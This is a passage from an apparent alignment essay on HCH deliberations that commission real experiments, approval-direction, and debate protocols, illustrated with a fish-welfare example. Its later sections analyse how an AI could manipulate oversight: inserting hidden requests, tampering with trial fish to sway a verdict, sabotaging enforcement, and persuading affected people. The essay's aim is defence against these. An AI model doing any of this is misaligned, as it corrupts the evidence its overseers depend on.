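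0.9p + 0.7(1 - p) = 0.7 + 0.2p.

This is better than 80% only if p is greater than one half. If p is less than one half, and HCH gets only one request, HCH does better to ask for the less accurate trial. The final answer then depends partly on what the approvers can understand.

The approvers can at least ask HCH a new question, such as "What could go wrong if we carry out this request?", and the round that answers it wouldn't injure any fish. They could also ask for a simpler trial that would settle most of the original question. They would still have to decide how far to trust the explanation.

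### Judging actions instead of outcomes

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-direction, a general way for an AI to choose its actions. He imagined an AI called Arthur that works for Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

A goal-directed AI chooses actions for their results. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximizes

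E[U(w) | a],

where w is the world that results and U(w) is how good Hugh would judge that world to be after reflection. An approval-directed AI picks the action that maximizes

E[V(a)],

where V(a) is how good Hugh would judge the action itself to be. Hugh will usually care about results when he rates an action, but he can also object to how Arthur gets them.

An experiment is an action like any other, so Arthur would order the fish trial if he expected Hugh to rate it above the alternatives. In *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano considers a much worse experiment, in which an AI takes its user's brain apart to learn about the user's values. A goal-directed AI trying to learn these values as accurately as possible might consider this an excellent idea. An approval-directed AI would easily predict that the user wouldn't approve. The user could make an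 exception only if the AI's evidence was strong enough and the case urgent enough to justify something so drastic.

Christiano also thinks that actions are easier to judge than whole worlds. Someone who judges a possible future may have to evaluate billions of years of life in societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To judge an AI's action, he argues, a person needs to know only what the AI knows. In his example, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the evidence and thinking time the AI has. *Indirect decision theory*, another of Christiano's essays on Arbital, explains that a consequence Hugh would like can't affect the AI's choice unless the AI can anticipate that he will like it.

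With HCH, however, the approvers don't know everything that the requester knows. One solution is to define Hugh's considered rating as the verdict of a separate round of HCH on whether the experiment is a good idea. The judge is then as wise as the requester, but it may share the requester's mistakes. If people judge the request without AI help, their check is more independent but less well informed.

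Christiano prefers a middle course, in which people rate actions with help from existing AI systems and the AI learns from these ratings. He suggests that people might spend a week or so on this reflection, and says it is a big open question whether that would inform them well enough. Arthur is also limited by Hugh's judgment, because he takes only actions that look good to both of them. If he plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

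The way Hugh rates actions also matters. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will collapse. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so he crosses.

Hugh can avoid this by making the ratings reflect how bad the consequences would be. If he gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a crossing that ends in a collapse -1,000, Arthur's expected rating for crossing is

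0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-1,000) = -9.01,

and he takes the detour. Or Hugh can rate the crossing highly only if Arthur himself has good reason to think it is safe. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. An approver who knows that an experimental drug won't harm the other fish in a bay should likewise give a low rating to a request to release it from an AI that hasn't checked.

Approval-direction also removes one reason to influence the person giving the ratings. Suppose action X would put Hugh in a good mood and raise all his ratings by 0.2, while action Y wouldn't affect his mood.

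| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh in his usual mood | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hugh in a good mood | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An AI that maximized its rating would do X and receive 0.7, because Y would receive only 0.6. Arthur compares the two actions with Hugh in the same mood, and he does Y because it has the higher rating in both rows. For Arthur to learn this comparison, Hugh also has to rate actions that Arthur doesn't take. But a misleading description of Y could still raise its rating relative to X, so the approvers can't rely on this comparison alone for protection.

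### Judging an experiment before seeing the result

In 2022 Christiano discussed a training scheme that applies approval to an AI's use of outside tools. One part of the model, the planner, proposes actions. Another part, the supervisor, answers questions about their effects, such as how turning on a machine would affect a room's temperature. A person uses these answers to decide how much to reward the planner. Both parts learn from the same data.

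Suppose the planner wants to use a calculator. In the version Christiano usually has in mind, the supervisor judges this step before seeing what the calculator returns. If the step would produce information that helps kill people but doesn't help anyone understand the consequences of plans, the planner is likely to get a low reward. If the planner does use the calculator, they both see the result and can change their beliefs.

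This is a good model for approving experiments. If the approvers judge the fish trial before it starts, HCH gets no credit for a reckless request that happens to turn out well and no blame for a sensible one that teaches nobody anything. However, the approvers may keep allowing a kind of trial that sounds useful but rarely is. To avoid this, they should see every result that HCH sees and consider earlier trials when judging the next request.

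A critic in the discussion worried that the planner would learn new strategies by trying things out in the world, and might gradually become part of a larger system of planner and tools that the supervisor couldn't understand. Christiano replied that whatever helped the planner improve should help the supervisor too, since both would see the results of the same experiments. The person could also give a plan a low rating because it would make later plans harder to check. Christiano concentrates on the case where the planner has some implicit understanding of a plan's consequences that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions.

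Human approvers don't automatically improve along with the AI in this way. The AI that estimates HCH may get better every month, while the approvers remain the same people with the same few days per request. In amplification and distillation, they could use the newest model to help examine its own requests, but it might overlook the same things when reviewing a request as when making it. An older model would have less insight but might still notice a mistake that came from the latest round of training.

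## How many experiments HCH would ask for and how long they would take

People who spend three days on each request can judge about a hundred a year. HCH might make far more requests than that. Its nodes are imaginary people, so adding another million takes no resources, but each trial they request would occupy a real tank and a technician for weeks.

### Counting the requests

Suppose every node asks ten sub-questions and the tree continues for six levels below the top. It then has

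1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

nodes. At two days per node, one person would need about 6,000 years to do all this thinking. That is no problem for a definition, but if 1% of the nodes ask for a trial, people have to run about 11,100 trials. Laboratories that can manage 100 a year would take 111 years and use about 667,000 fish. With one more level of sub-questions, they would take more than 1,100 years.

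The 1% figure is invented. The real one could be lower, because many nodes would only check arithmetic or compare old studies. It could also be higher, because a node that wants a trial doesn't know how many others want one.

Many requests would be duplicates, since the nodes are all copies of Hugh working on parts of the same question. People could run each trial once and send the result to everyone who asked for it. How much this saves depends on how many different experiments the copies think of. If each request is equally likely to be for any of them, the savings look like this:

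| Different experiments the nodes might request | Trials left after merging | Time at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 6,700 | 67 years |
| 100,000 | 10,500 | 105 years |

Merging saves many trials if the nodes keep requesting the same few hundred, but very few if each node wants something slightly different. It also means that an error in one trial affects every node that relies on it. If 200 nodes rely on one trial that is right 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all 200 get the wrong result. People could run the trial three times and use the majority result, which would be right 97% of the time if the errors were independent and would still take 197 fewer trials than the nodes asked for.

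HCH could also work within a budget. If the top node had 100 trials, it could assign ten to each of its sub-questions, and the node answering each one could assign one trial to each of its own sub-questions. Most nodes further down would get none. HCH would do better to assign the trials only after the nodes had reported which results could affect the ban.

### Experiments that have to wait for one another

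Some trials can't start until others have finished. The first might look for a dose of painkiller that doesn't make healthy fish hungry, the second would give that dose to injured fish, and the third would depend on how those fish behaved. Six such trials of three months each take 18 months. Merging them can't shorten this because each trial is different, and neither can extra laboratories, which would have nothing to do until the previous result came in.

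In general, if people have to run n trials at a rate of r a year, and the longest chain has d trials that take t years each, the whole program takes at least as long as the larger of

n/r and d × t.

For 11,111 trials and an 18-month chain, laboratories that run about 7,400 trials a year would finish all the trials in the same 18 months that the chain takes. Building more laboratories after that saves no time.

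Working in rounds can make the delay much worse. If each round returned only one request, 11,111 three-month trials would take almost 2,800 years. A round should therefore return every trial that is ready to start.

The only way to shorten the chain itself is to start trials before anyone knows whether they are needed. If each trial has two possible results, people could run the first trial, both possible second trials, all four possible third trials and so on at the same time. That takes three months but requires 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 trials, 57 of which would turn out to be unnecessary.

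As a compromise, people could use a predictor and start at once all six trials that would follow if its predictions were correct. After three months they would see where it first went wrong, discard the later trials and start again from there. If each prediction is right 80% of the time, an average of one of the five that matter will be wrong. On average, the chain then takes six months instead of 18, and people discard three trials.

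| How people run the chain | Trials | Fish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 6 | 360 | 18 months |
| Following the predictions | 9 on average | 540 on average | 6 months on average |
| Every possible trial at once | 63 | 3,780 | 3 months |

Computer processors save time in a similar way, by predicting which instructions will come next, but their wrong predictions don't injure anything. The method also fails if a later trial needs the same fish as an earlier one, or if a trial has a result nobody expected.

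Waiting for results may be acceptable, but it can also do harm. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article about studying people in order to align AI, suggests delaying a decision that might be catastrophic and gathering more data first, because inaction is hopefully safe. But if the fishing boats catch 100,000 fish a month, they will catch 1.8 million during an 18-month chain of trials. If the fish feel pain, the delay is far worse for them than the trials. A temporary ban would protect the fish, but the crews would lose income while it lasted.

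### Requests from nodes that nobody runs

In amplification and distillation, the model answers a person's sub-questions directly, so nobody works through most of the tree's 1,111,111 nodes. Christiano has pointed out that only a handful of nodes are active at a time during training, with the neural network replacing the rest. An inefficient tree therefore needn't make training slow.

Suppose people work on 5,000 questions during training and want a trial for 1% of them. The laboratories receive 50 requests and finish the trials in six months. HCH as defined would have made about 11,100 requests, so nearly all of them would come from nodes that nobody runs. What happens at those nodes depends on what the model has learned from the 50 requests people made.

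That depends on what people record. Suppose a person asks for the painkiller trial, waits three months and writes, "These fish probably feel pain, because the treated ones fed sooner." If the model trains only on the question and this final answer, it learns to give such answers immediately. When someone asks it about another species, it may describe a trial that never took place. People can avoid this by recording two examples. In the first, the model has only the question, and the correct response is to ask for the trial. In the second, it also has the result, and the correct response is the conclusion.

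The model could still learn to ask too rarely. If it never asked for a trial, it would still agree with people on 99% of the training questions, so its average score would be high. People would have to check the other 1% separately, and 50 examples may not be enough to teach it when to ask. They could make more examples without hurting any fish by taking questions that past experiments have settled, removing the decisive result from the data and seeing whether the model asks for it.

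It could also learn to ask too often, since it doesn't bear the burden of running the trials. People could limit this by, for example, approving a trial on 60 fish only if it would raise the chance of a correct verdict by at least five percentage points. The painkiller trial would qualify because it raises that chance from 70% to 90%, but a trial that is right only 65% of the time would not, because the verdict is already 70% likely to be correct without it.

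### How a debate can check a large tree

If a model answers on behalf of a million nodes, people need a way to check the answer without redoing all the nodes' work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AIs argue about the answer in front of a human judge. Each AI tries to win, and the hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

They supported this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. For a question of 100 symbols, n³ is a million steps, whereas 2^n is more than 10^30. The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponentially long. For example, somebody who worked through a tree of questions with 1,111,111 nodes one branch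 at a time would need to keep track of only the seven nodes on the current path and the answers received so far.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. They showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a debate with polynomially many turns can settle any question in PSPACE. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. She then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 steps only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

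Irving and colleagues also pointed out that PSPACE can be defined either by games like this, which correspond to debate, or by recursion to a polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. The two definitions are equivalent, so the two methods should be about equally powerful in theory. They described these results as analogies and didn't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

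A debate could require fewer experiments because it follows only one path through the tree. For example, Alice says that HCH would ban the fishing method. Bob replies that her answer on fish pain is wrong, then that one of the ten answers beneath it is wrong, and so on, until after six steps they disagree about a single node. People might then have to run only that node's trial, instead of 11,111 trials.

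But Alice and Bob need to know what results the other trials would give, or Bob can't tell where she went wrong. Irving and colleagues noted that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the result is never revealed, and the same is true of a trial that nobody will run. They also said that an AI acting in the world needs a separate debate for each action, because it can't choose an action until it has taken the previous one. So a chain of six trials needs at least six debates and still takes 18 months.

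### Adding a source of answers that nobody can compute

The judge in the prime-number example can check the last step by calculation, but a question about fish has to go to a laboratory. Complexity theorists call a source of answers like the laboratory an oracle. (This is different from Armstrong and O'Rourke's question-answering AI.) A computation can send the oracle a question and get an answer in one step, but it can't inspect how the oracle produced the answer.

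Many famous results no longer hold once a computation can consult an oracle. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE. His proof turns the whole computation into algebra, which is possible for a program but not for a physical experiment. The debate result still holds because the judge consults the oracle when the debaters reach the end of a path. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on debate from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the typical computation as a recursive tree with questions to people at its ends. Putting laboratories at some of those ends gives something very close to HCH with experiments.

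The 2018 result allowed both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest one might have needed an impossible amount of it to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes T steps, each honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is not much more than doing the computation once. The number of oracle queries the judge needs does not grow with T. These bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

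Experiments don't always give the same result, which lets a debater cheat. Suppose each of ten trials has an 86% chance of a positive result, and Alice claims that all ten were negative. Each claim is believable by itself, with a 14% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is about three in a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having Alice state only the probability of each result. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither can choose it. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge estimates the true one by consulting the oracle repeatedly.

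The proof requires that small errors in these probabilities don't have a large effect on the final answer. Let M be the computation, O the true oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every question it might receive,

change in M's chance of answering yes < K × largest difference between O and O′,

where the difference is in their chances of answering yes to the same query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge then needs a number of queries proportional to K², regardless of how long the computation is. If Alice's claim is true, she wins at least 60% of the time when she argues honestly. If it is false, an honest Bob holds her to at most 40%. Repeating the debate and going with the majority makes the verdict more reliable.

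K can be large. Suppose HCH will support the ban only if 20 different trials all come out positive, and each has a 99% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 are positive is about 82%. Raising each trial's chance by 1 percentage point, to 100%, would raise the chance that all 20 are positive by just over 18 points. K therefore has to be more than 18, and the judge needs over 300 times as many queries as when K is 1. A deliberation that allowed a few trials to fail could be much easier to check.

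A number of samples proportional to K² can be very large even when K is 1. In the published protocol, the judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. With natural logarithms, this is about 20 million samples when K is 1. At 60 fish per trial, resolving a single objection would use about 1.2 billion fish. These figures come from a proof and aren't meant for planning laboratory work, and the researchers' computer-checked version uses different constants. But any judge who has to estimate a probability needs to repeat the trial. Estimating one to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 100 trials, or 6,000 fish.

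### Whether a physical experiment counts as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intended their oracle to include sources such as search results and readings from cameras and sensors, as well as human judgment. But their main example is a review of existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and it involves no new experiments. When Bob objects that Alice was wrong to exclude a study, the judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw.

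A feeding trial fits the theorem reasonably well, because the theorem allows for noise and technicians can repeat the trial with new fish. The theorem counts three months in the laboratory as a single step, but that matters less if people have enough tanks to run all the repetitions at once. The repetitions have to be independent, which they aren't if all the fish come from one sick batch. Repetition also doesn't help if the drug itself makes fish hungry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is simply wrong about some things.

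The year-long fishing ban fits the theorem badly because the theorem's oracle is the same after every query, while a harbor changes once the crews have sold their boats. The judge can't repeat the year a hundred times to find out whether the crews had an 86% chance of finding work, and one good year is compatible with a 60% chance as well as an 86% one.

The theorem also reduces queries only for the judge. Alice and Bob still have to know, or be able to predict, the oracle's answers throughout the computation. In the proposed training, they do this using what they have already learned about human judgment. After training, people run the debate without consulting the oracle and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Debate applied to HCH is therefore a version of the view that an AI should predict the results. Its advantage is that people no longer have to look for errors by choosing trials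 at random, because Bob could point out a wrong prediction if he knew which one it was. He would be little help if he knew no more about the fish than Alice did.

### Later work on cheaper checking

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with arguments whose flaws are too hard for an honest debater to find. UK AISI lists several open problems with it. For example, the proof that an honest prover can succeed requires the prover to estimate probabilities accurately, so that it knows which part of the argument to examine next. That would be hard to do for experiments nobody has run, given how poorly current models rank laboratory results.

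In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. If the computation is a circuit of s simple logical steps, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For about a million steps (2^20), that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob objects to, one for the result Alice claimed for that step and two for its inputs. More generally, if a debate of polynomial length can settle a question, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This is encouraging for the judge's time, but it assumes that the facts are already written down, so it doesn't reduce the time spent in the laboratory.

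A debate also needs two AIs of similar ability, at least one of them honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed methods that need only one AI, which people don't have to trust. They cite a proof that no such method can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. If the answer depends on every oracle reply being correct, the judge has to check every reply.

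The main solution is to require a computation whose answer stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's replies are wrong. The judge then needs roughly d/ε queries, where d is the number of levels of queries that depend on earlier ones. Ignoring constants, if an HCH ran 11,111 trials in six levels and could tolerate errors in 1% of them, the judge would need about 600 queries. A second version needs only about 100, but it is secure only against an AI with limited computing power.

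Requiring this of human judgments seems reasonable, since people make mistakes and an answer that depended on one person's opinion wouldn't mean much. The requirement is less natural for experiments. If a single painkiller trial decides whether HCH supports the ban, one false report can change the answer, so the computation isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. To withstand errors in 1% of all the trials, people would have to repeat the painkiller trial more than 220 times, with over 13,000 fish.

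They also have a method that needs only one query, provided the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, so the method could in principle check HCH's use of a library of published fish studies, but not a trial that isn't in the library yet.

### What each view costs

Take the same 11,111 requests, with 100 trials a year and a longest chain of 18 months. Suppose also that people check 1% of a predictor's answers with real trials.

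| View | Real trials | Waiting time | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deliberation uses only the data it is given | None | None | Estimating HCH's answer |
| Experiments take place in an imagined world | None | None | Also estimating what happens in that world |
| An AI predicts the results | About 111 | About 13 months | Also 11,111 predictions |
| People run every trial between rounds | 11,111, or 1,000 if the rest are duplicates | 111 years, or 10 years | Also reworking the tree after each batch of results |

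The zeros in the first row apply only if HCH gives a final verdict. If it answers with a plan, people still have to run the trials in the plan. The plan also becomes impossible to write, because the number of possible combinations of results for 11,111 yes-or-no trials has 3,345 digits. An imagined world avoids this problem because the AI needs to consider only a sample of the results.

Predicting results would be faster than running the experiments. If an AI agent spent eight hours on each request, the limit in Tu and colleagues' tests, a thousand copies could finish in about four days. Predicting a chain of six experiments would take two days instead of 18 months, but if each prediction were right 80% of the time, all six would be right only 26% of the time.

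The main obstacle to running every trial for real is the 111 years it would take, rather than the computation. If an AI reworked only the seven nodes on the path from each result to the top, it would make about 78,000 node revisions in total, compared with about 12 billion if it reworked the whole tree each time. A government that wanted an answer within a year could run about 100 of the 11,111 trials and would need predictions or imagined results to decide which ones.

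## How experiments can be used to manipulate the deliberation

A government that can run only 100 of 11,111 trials has to choose which ones, and whoever chooses has some influence over what HCH concludes. So does anyone who runs the trials, reports the results or predicts them. A fishing company might want HCH to reject the ban, and so might an AI that would have to enforce it. If either can change the evidence Hugh uses, it doesn't need to interfere with his reasoning.

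Someone trying to manipulate the deliberation through experiments can shape the requests sent to laboratories, choose which results come back, interfere with the fish, or influence the predictions that replace real trials.

### Requests with hidden effects

A request for an experiment affects the world even if nobody reads the result, because somebody orders a drug, hires a technician and sends instructions to a laboratory. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a similar problem with oracles, which is that even a perfectly confined AI affects the world through its answers. In practice, the requests that reach the approvers come from an AI's estimate of what HCH would ask for, so a badly trained AI could insert requests of its own.

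The danger is greatest if people run every approved trial between rounds. If they run only a random 1% of requests to check a predictor, an AI that needs three particular trials has a one-in-a-million chance of getting all three. The final plan from a sealed deliberation could include a harmful experiment, but people can study the whole plan before they act on it. If the experiments take place in an imagined world, nobody orders a real one.

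People who approve a complicated request may not foresee its effects. One remedy is to let the AI choose only from a list of trials that people have already checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a similar limit on an AI's answers, in a design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. At the extreme, the oracle can answer only yes or no, and neither answer is likely to get it released. A list of 32 standard trials would stop the AI from adding an unusual chemical or a persuasive covering letter to its request, but it would also stop HCH from asking for a useful trial that nobody had put on the list.

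Requests that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Choosing one of 32 trials takes five bits of information, or five yes-or-no choices. Two requests allow 1,024 combinations, and ten allow more than a quadrillion, too many for anyone to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem with two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. If people can't judge the first half until they have seen the second, each oracle could deliver half of a dangerous message. They recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, and giving the oracle no stake in later answers. HCH would then have to handle requests one at a time, which is far too slow for thousands of trials.

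They also suggest a way to judge advice whose value isn't obvious afterward. If an oracle recommends a research project, people can fund both that project and one picked at random, then compare the two. Similarly, approvers could run a random trial from the list alongside each one HCH requests, though this would take twice as many fish. If HCH's choices were no more informative than the random ones, the approvers would have a reason to ask what else the requests were achieving.

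### Real results that somebody has selected

Suppose a drug has no effect on feeding, and laboratories test it in 20 separate trials. They count a result as positive if chance alone would produce one that strong only 5% of the time. The chance of at least one positive result is

1 - 0.95^20 = 64%.

If the fishing company shows HCH only that trial, HCH may draw the wrong conclusion even though the result is real.

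The painkiller trial shows how much a selected result is worth. It comes out positive 90% of the time if the fish feel pain and 10% of the time if they don't. An animal-welfare group that wants a ban runs it 20 times and reports one positive result. If the fish feel pain, the group is practically certain to get one. If they don't, it still gets one 88% of the time. So the result should raise the probability of pain from 70% to only

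0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.88) = 73%.

| What HCH learns | Probability of pain it should reach |
|---|---|
| The only trial was positive | 95% |
| At least one of 20 trials was positive | 73% |
| Exactly two of 20 trials were positive | Almost 0% |

The usual defence is to fix the plan before the experiments begin. The plan states how many trials there will be, how many fish each will use, what the observer will measure and when each trial will stop. It has to specify the measurement because a single trial with 20 unrelated measurements gives the same 64% chance of a false positive as 20 trials. People then report every result. If HCH knows there were 20 trials, it can also set a stricter standard and accept only results that chance would produce at most 0.25% of the time. This reduces the chance of any false positive among the 20 to about 5%.

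Working in rounds makes it fairly easy to notice unreported results, because HCH's request can serve as the experimental plan. People can add a line to the record when they approve a trial and fill in the result later. A missing result will then be visible, and participants in the next round can ask why it is missing.

Independent replication helps too. If a second laboratory repeats the one positive trial of the useless drug, it has only a 5% chance of another false positive, so the chance of misleading HCH falls from 64% to about 3%. But the second laboratory has to report whatever it finds, because a company that can secretly pay for 20 replications can report only those that come out positive.

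Selective evidence could mislead the deliberation on all four views, including the one that allows no experiments. Someone chose the studies that a sealed HCH starts with. If journals had published mostly positive results, Hugh would have a biased library and no way to order a replication. He could correct for the bias only if the library also contained information on how journals choose what to publish. A predictor trained on the same studies would predict too many effects, as would an AI that filled in the results of imagined trials. Running randomly chosen trials for real would at least expose the predictor's bias.

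HCH can even mislead itself this way. If ten nodes report on ten trials and the node above them passes on only the most striking result, the top node is no better off than if the company had selected it.

### When the AI can affect the fish

A complete record is no help if somebody has interfered with the fish. The AI that carries out HCH's verdict may have a motive to do so. Suppose it scores 1 if the world ends up as HCH decided and 0 if it doesn't. It is certain to succeed if HCH allows the fishing method, but has only a 60% chance of enforcing a ban. HCH will ban the method if the trial is positive, which happens 66% of the time. If the AI leaves the trial alone, its expected score is

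0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 1 = 0.74.

If it makes sure the trial comes out negative, its expected score is 1.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such a motive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. An arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. In the fishing example, one path is

AI's action → condition of the fish → trial result → HCH's verdict → AI's score.

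They say that an AI has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a better score. The AI has such an incentive on the trial result if its choice would still matter to its score when its decision affected the trial result and nothing else. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the AI's decision through the variable to the AI's score. Here the path runs through the fish, the result and the verdict, so the AI could have a motive to influence all three.

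In a sealed HCH, the AI would still benefit if it could choose the verdict, but its actions can't affect it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between benefiting from control and having it, using the example of a program that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The program would benefit from choosing the opinions its users arrive with, but it can't affect those. It can influence the opinions they form later, so it may show them posts that stir strong emotions and make their clicks easier to predict.

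Their remedy is to train a separate model on the user's original preferences and score the program on the clicks that model predicts for each post. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't raise the program's score. HCH's designers could likewise score the AI against the verdict HCH would reach if nobody had interfered with the fish. But they would have to know how the fish would have behaved without interference, which requires either a good predictor or some fish that the AI can't reach.

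People could also finish the trials before they launch the AI, since its actions can't change earlier results. QACI protects Hugh's answer in this way. But HCH then couldn't request new trials once the AI is running. Alternatively, people could score the AI in each round only on that round's verdict. This would remove its stake in the results of later trials, but also its reason to keep the laboratory in good order for them.

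Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A diagram shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, people have to know what causes what, and diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The theorem also covers only a single decision, so applying it to many rounds means assuming how the AI will act in the later ones. And removing a motive doesn't prevent accidents. An AI that sent patrol boats to enforce a temporary ban might frighten the fish that the laboratory was about to collect, even if the results couldn't affect its score.

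The most serious mistake would be to leave an arrow out of the diagram. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems, so an AI designed to be isolated may not be isolated in practice.

### Whether HCH listens to the AI

Readers of Christiano's 2012 formalization disagreed about a version of this problem. One worried that the AI would get the imagined human to define a goal that was easy to achieve, and thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the AI couldn't control the human's program if the program took no input from the AI.

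The reply works for a sealed HCH, but not for one that commissions experiments in a world where the AI is active, because the AI can influence HCH through the results. For example, suppose the AI enforces the year-long trial ban, and HCH wants to know how much trouble enforcement causes. An AI that would rather not enforce a permanent ban can enforce the trial ban clumsily, and HCH will correctly record that the ban caused a lot of trouble. Somebody else should enforce the trial ban, or HCH should compare several enforcers.

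The first reader's worry didn't require any physical contact. Hugh might simulate the AI to see how it would enforce a ban, find that it would do so brutally, and decide against the ban. An AI that foresaw this could gain by being the kind that enforces bans brutally. A causal diagram has no arrow for this influence, because Hugh is responding to his own prediction of the AI, and nothing the real AI does causes anything inside HCH. Cutting the path through the fish therefore doesn't solve this problem.

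### More laboratories and separate judges

Replication protects better against bad luck, such as a sick batch of fish, than against an AI that can reach several laboratories. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of gaining influence over each of three laboratories. If these chances are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of influencing all three. But if there is also a 5% chance that it controls the hatchery that supplies them all, the total chance rises to about 5%, and adding a hundred more laboratories with the same supplier wouldn't bring it below 5%.

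In their report for ARC, Christiano and colleagues express similar doubts about guarding the diamond with more cameras. They think independent sensors are worth having but may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is guarding it. Even a human inspector may not help, since in the worst case the AI disables the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

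They suggest that anyone who had to deal with such an AI at short notice should train several models to report what it knows, and treat an action as suspect if even one of them reports tampering. Laboratories could adopt the same rule and delay the verdict if any of them found signs of interference. This catches more problems than a majority vote, but it also produces more false alarms. If ten honest laboratories each independently raised a false alarm on 10% of verdicts, they would delay about 65% of them.

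The crews in the trial harbor pose a different problem, because the AI could influence what they want. Suppose HCH asks them after a year whether they are content. It may be easier for the AI to persuade them to be satisfied than to find them good jobs. Christiano and colleagues propose to separate the people who judge a possible future from the people who live in it. People in another future, whom the AI hasn't tried to win over, would question the AI about the crews and use its answers to judge how the crews were doing. Persuading the crews to be satisfied would no longer improve the rating.

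HCH already has some of this separation, since Hugh doesn't live in the harbor. But if he relies on what the crews tell him, the AI can still influence him through them. He would have to ask about their income, their health and what the AI had said to them, as well as whether they were happy. The judges also need truthful answers, so the proposal depends on training an AI to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues add that the judges may have different preferences from the people they judge. For example, someone from an inland town may not see why losing a boat matters. They call the complications serious but think the basic idea can probably work.

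### Averaging over futures that look equally good

An attacker who knows Hugh well may be able to mislead him without tampering with anything. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. A man watches the marketer's ten-second advertisement, and five years later he decides to devote his time to making paperclips. He can review those five years and find nothing wrong. An AI that honestly answered simple factual questions might not help him either, because the answers wouldn't let him tell a clever plan from random events that nobody understands.

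Their suggestion relies on the fact that such manipulation is rare unless somebody arranges it. Before the man saw the advertisement, he might have seen many others instead, and he had no strong preference among them. Almost all the possible versions of him who saw a different one think filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. If the AI averages over all these versions, the manipulated one counts for very little, and nobody has to work out how the manipulation happened.

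The same approach could protect HCH from a cleverly written laboratory report. Suppose there are 50 ways to describe a trial's result that Hugh would consider equally good. HCH would ask for another trial after reading any of 49 of these descriptions, but the remaining one would lead it to recommend an immediate permanent ban. If somebody deliberately chose that description, a rule that followed only the actual report would impose the ban. Averaging over all 50 descriptions gives the manipulative one a weight of 2%.

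When people average over possible reports of a trial, they need to vary the wording while keeping the result fixed. If they also varied what the fish did, they would be averaging over imagined results again and would lose what the real trial had taught them. Separating the two is straightforward when the report gives a number, but harder when a vet describes how the fish seemed, because the choice of words is part of the evidence.

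The AI would have to work out what might have happened if the marketer, or another AI, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even if people learn to get honest answers to factual questions. They hope that an AI facing a more capable attacker can at least reason in general terms about what the attacker might do, but they aren't certain.

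They also point out that the average may be wrong when good judgment depends on unusual conditions. Suppose people slowly go mad in almost any atmosphere except the one they evolved in. Averaging over all the atmospheres that seemed acceptable would make madness look like the correct result of careful thought. Fish trials could have the same problem. If 45 of 50 apparently suitable tanks are slightly too warm for the species, the average mostly shows how overheated fish behave.

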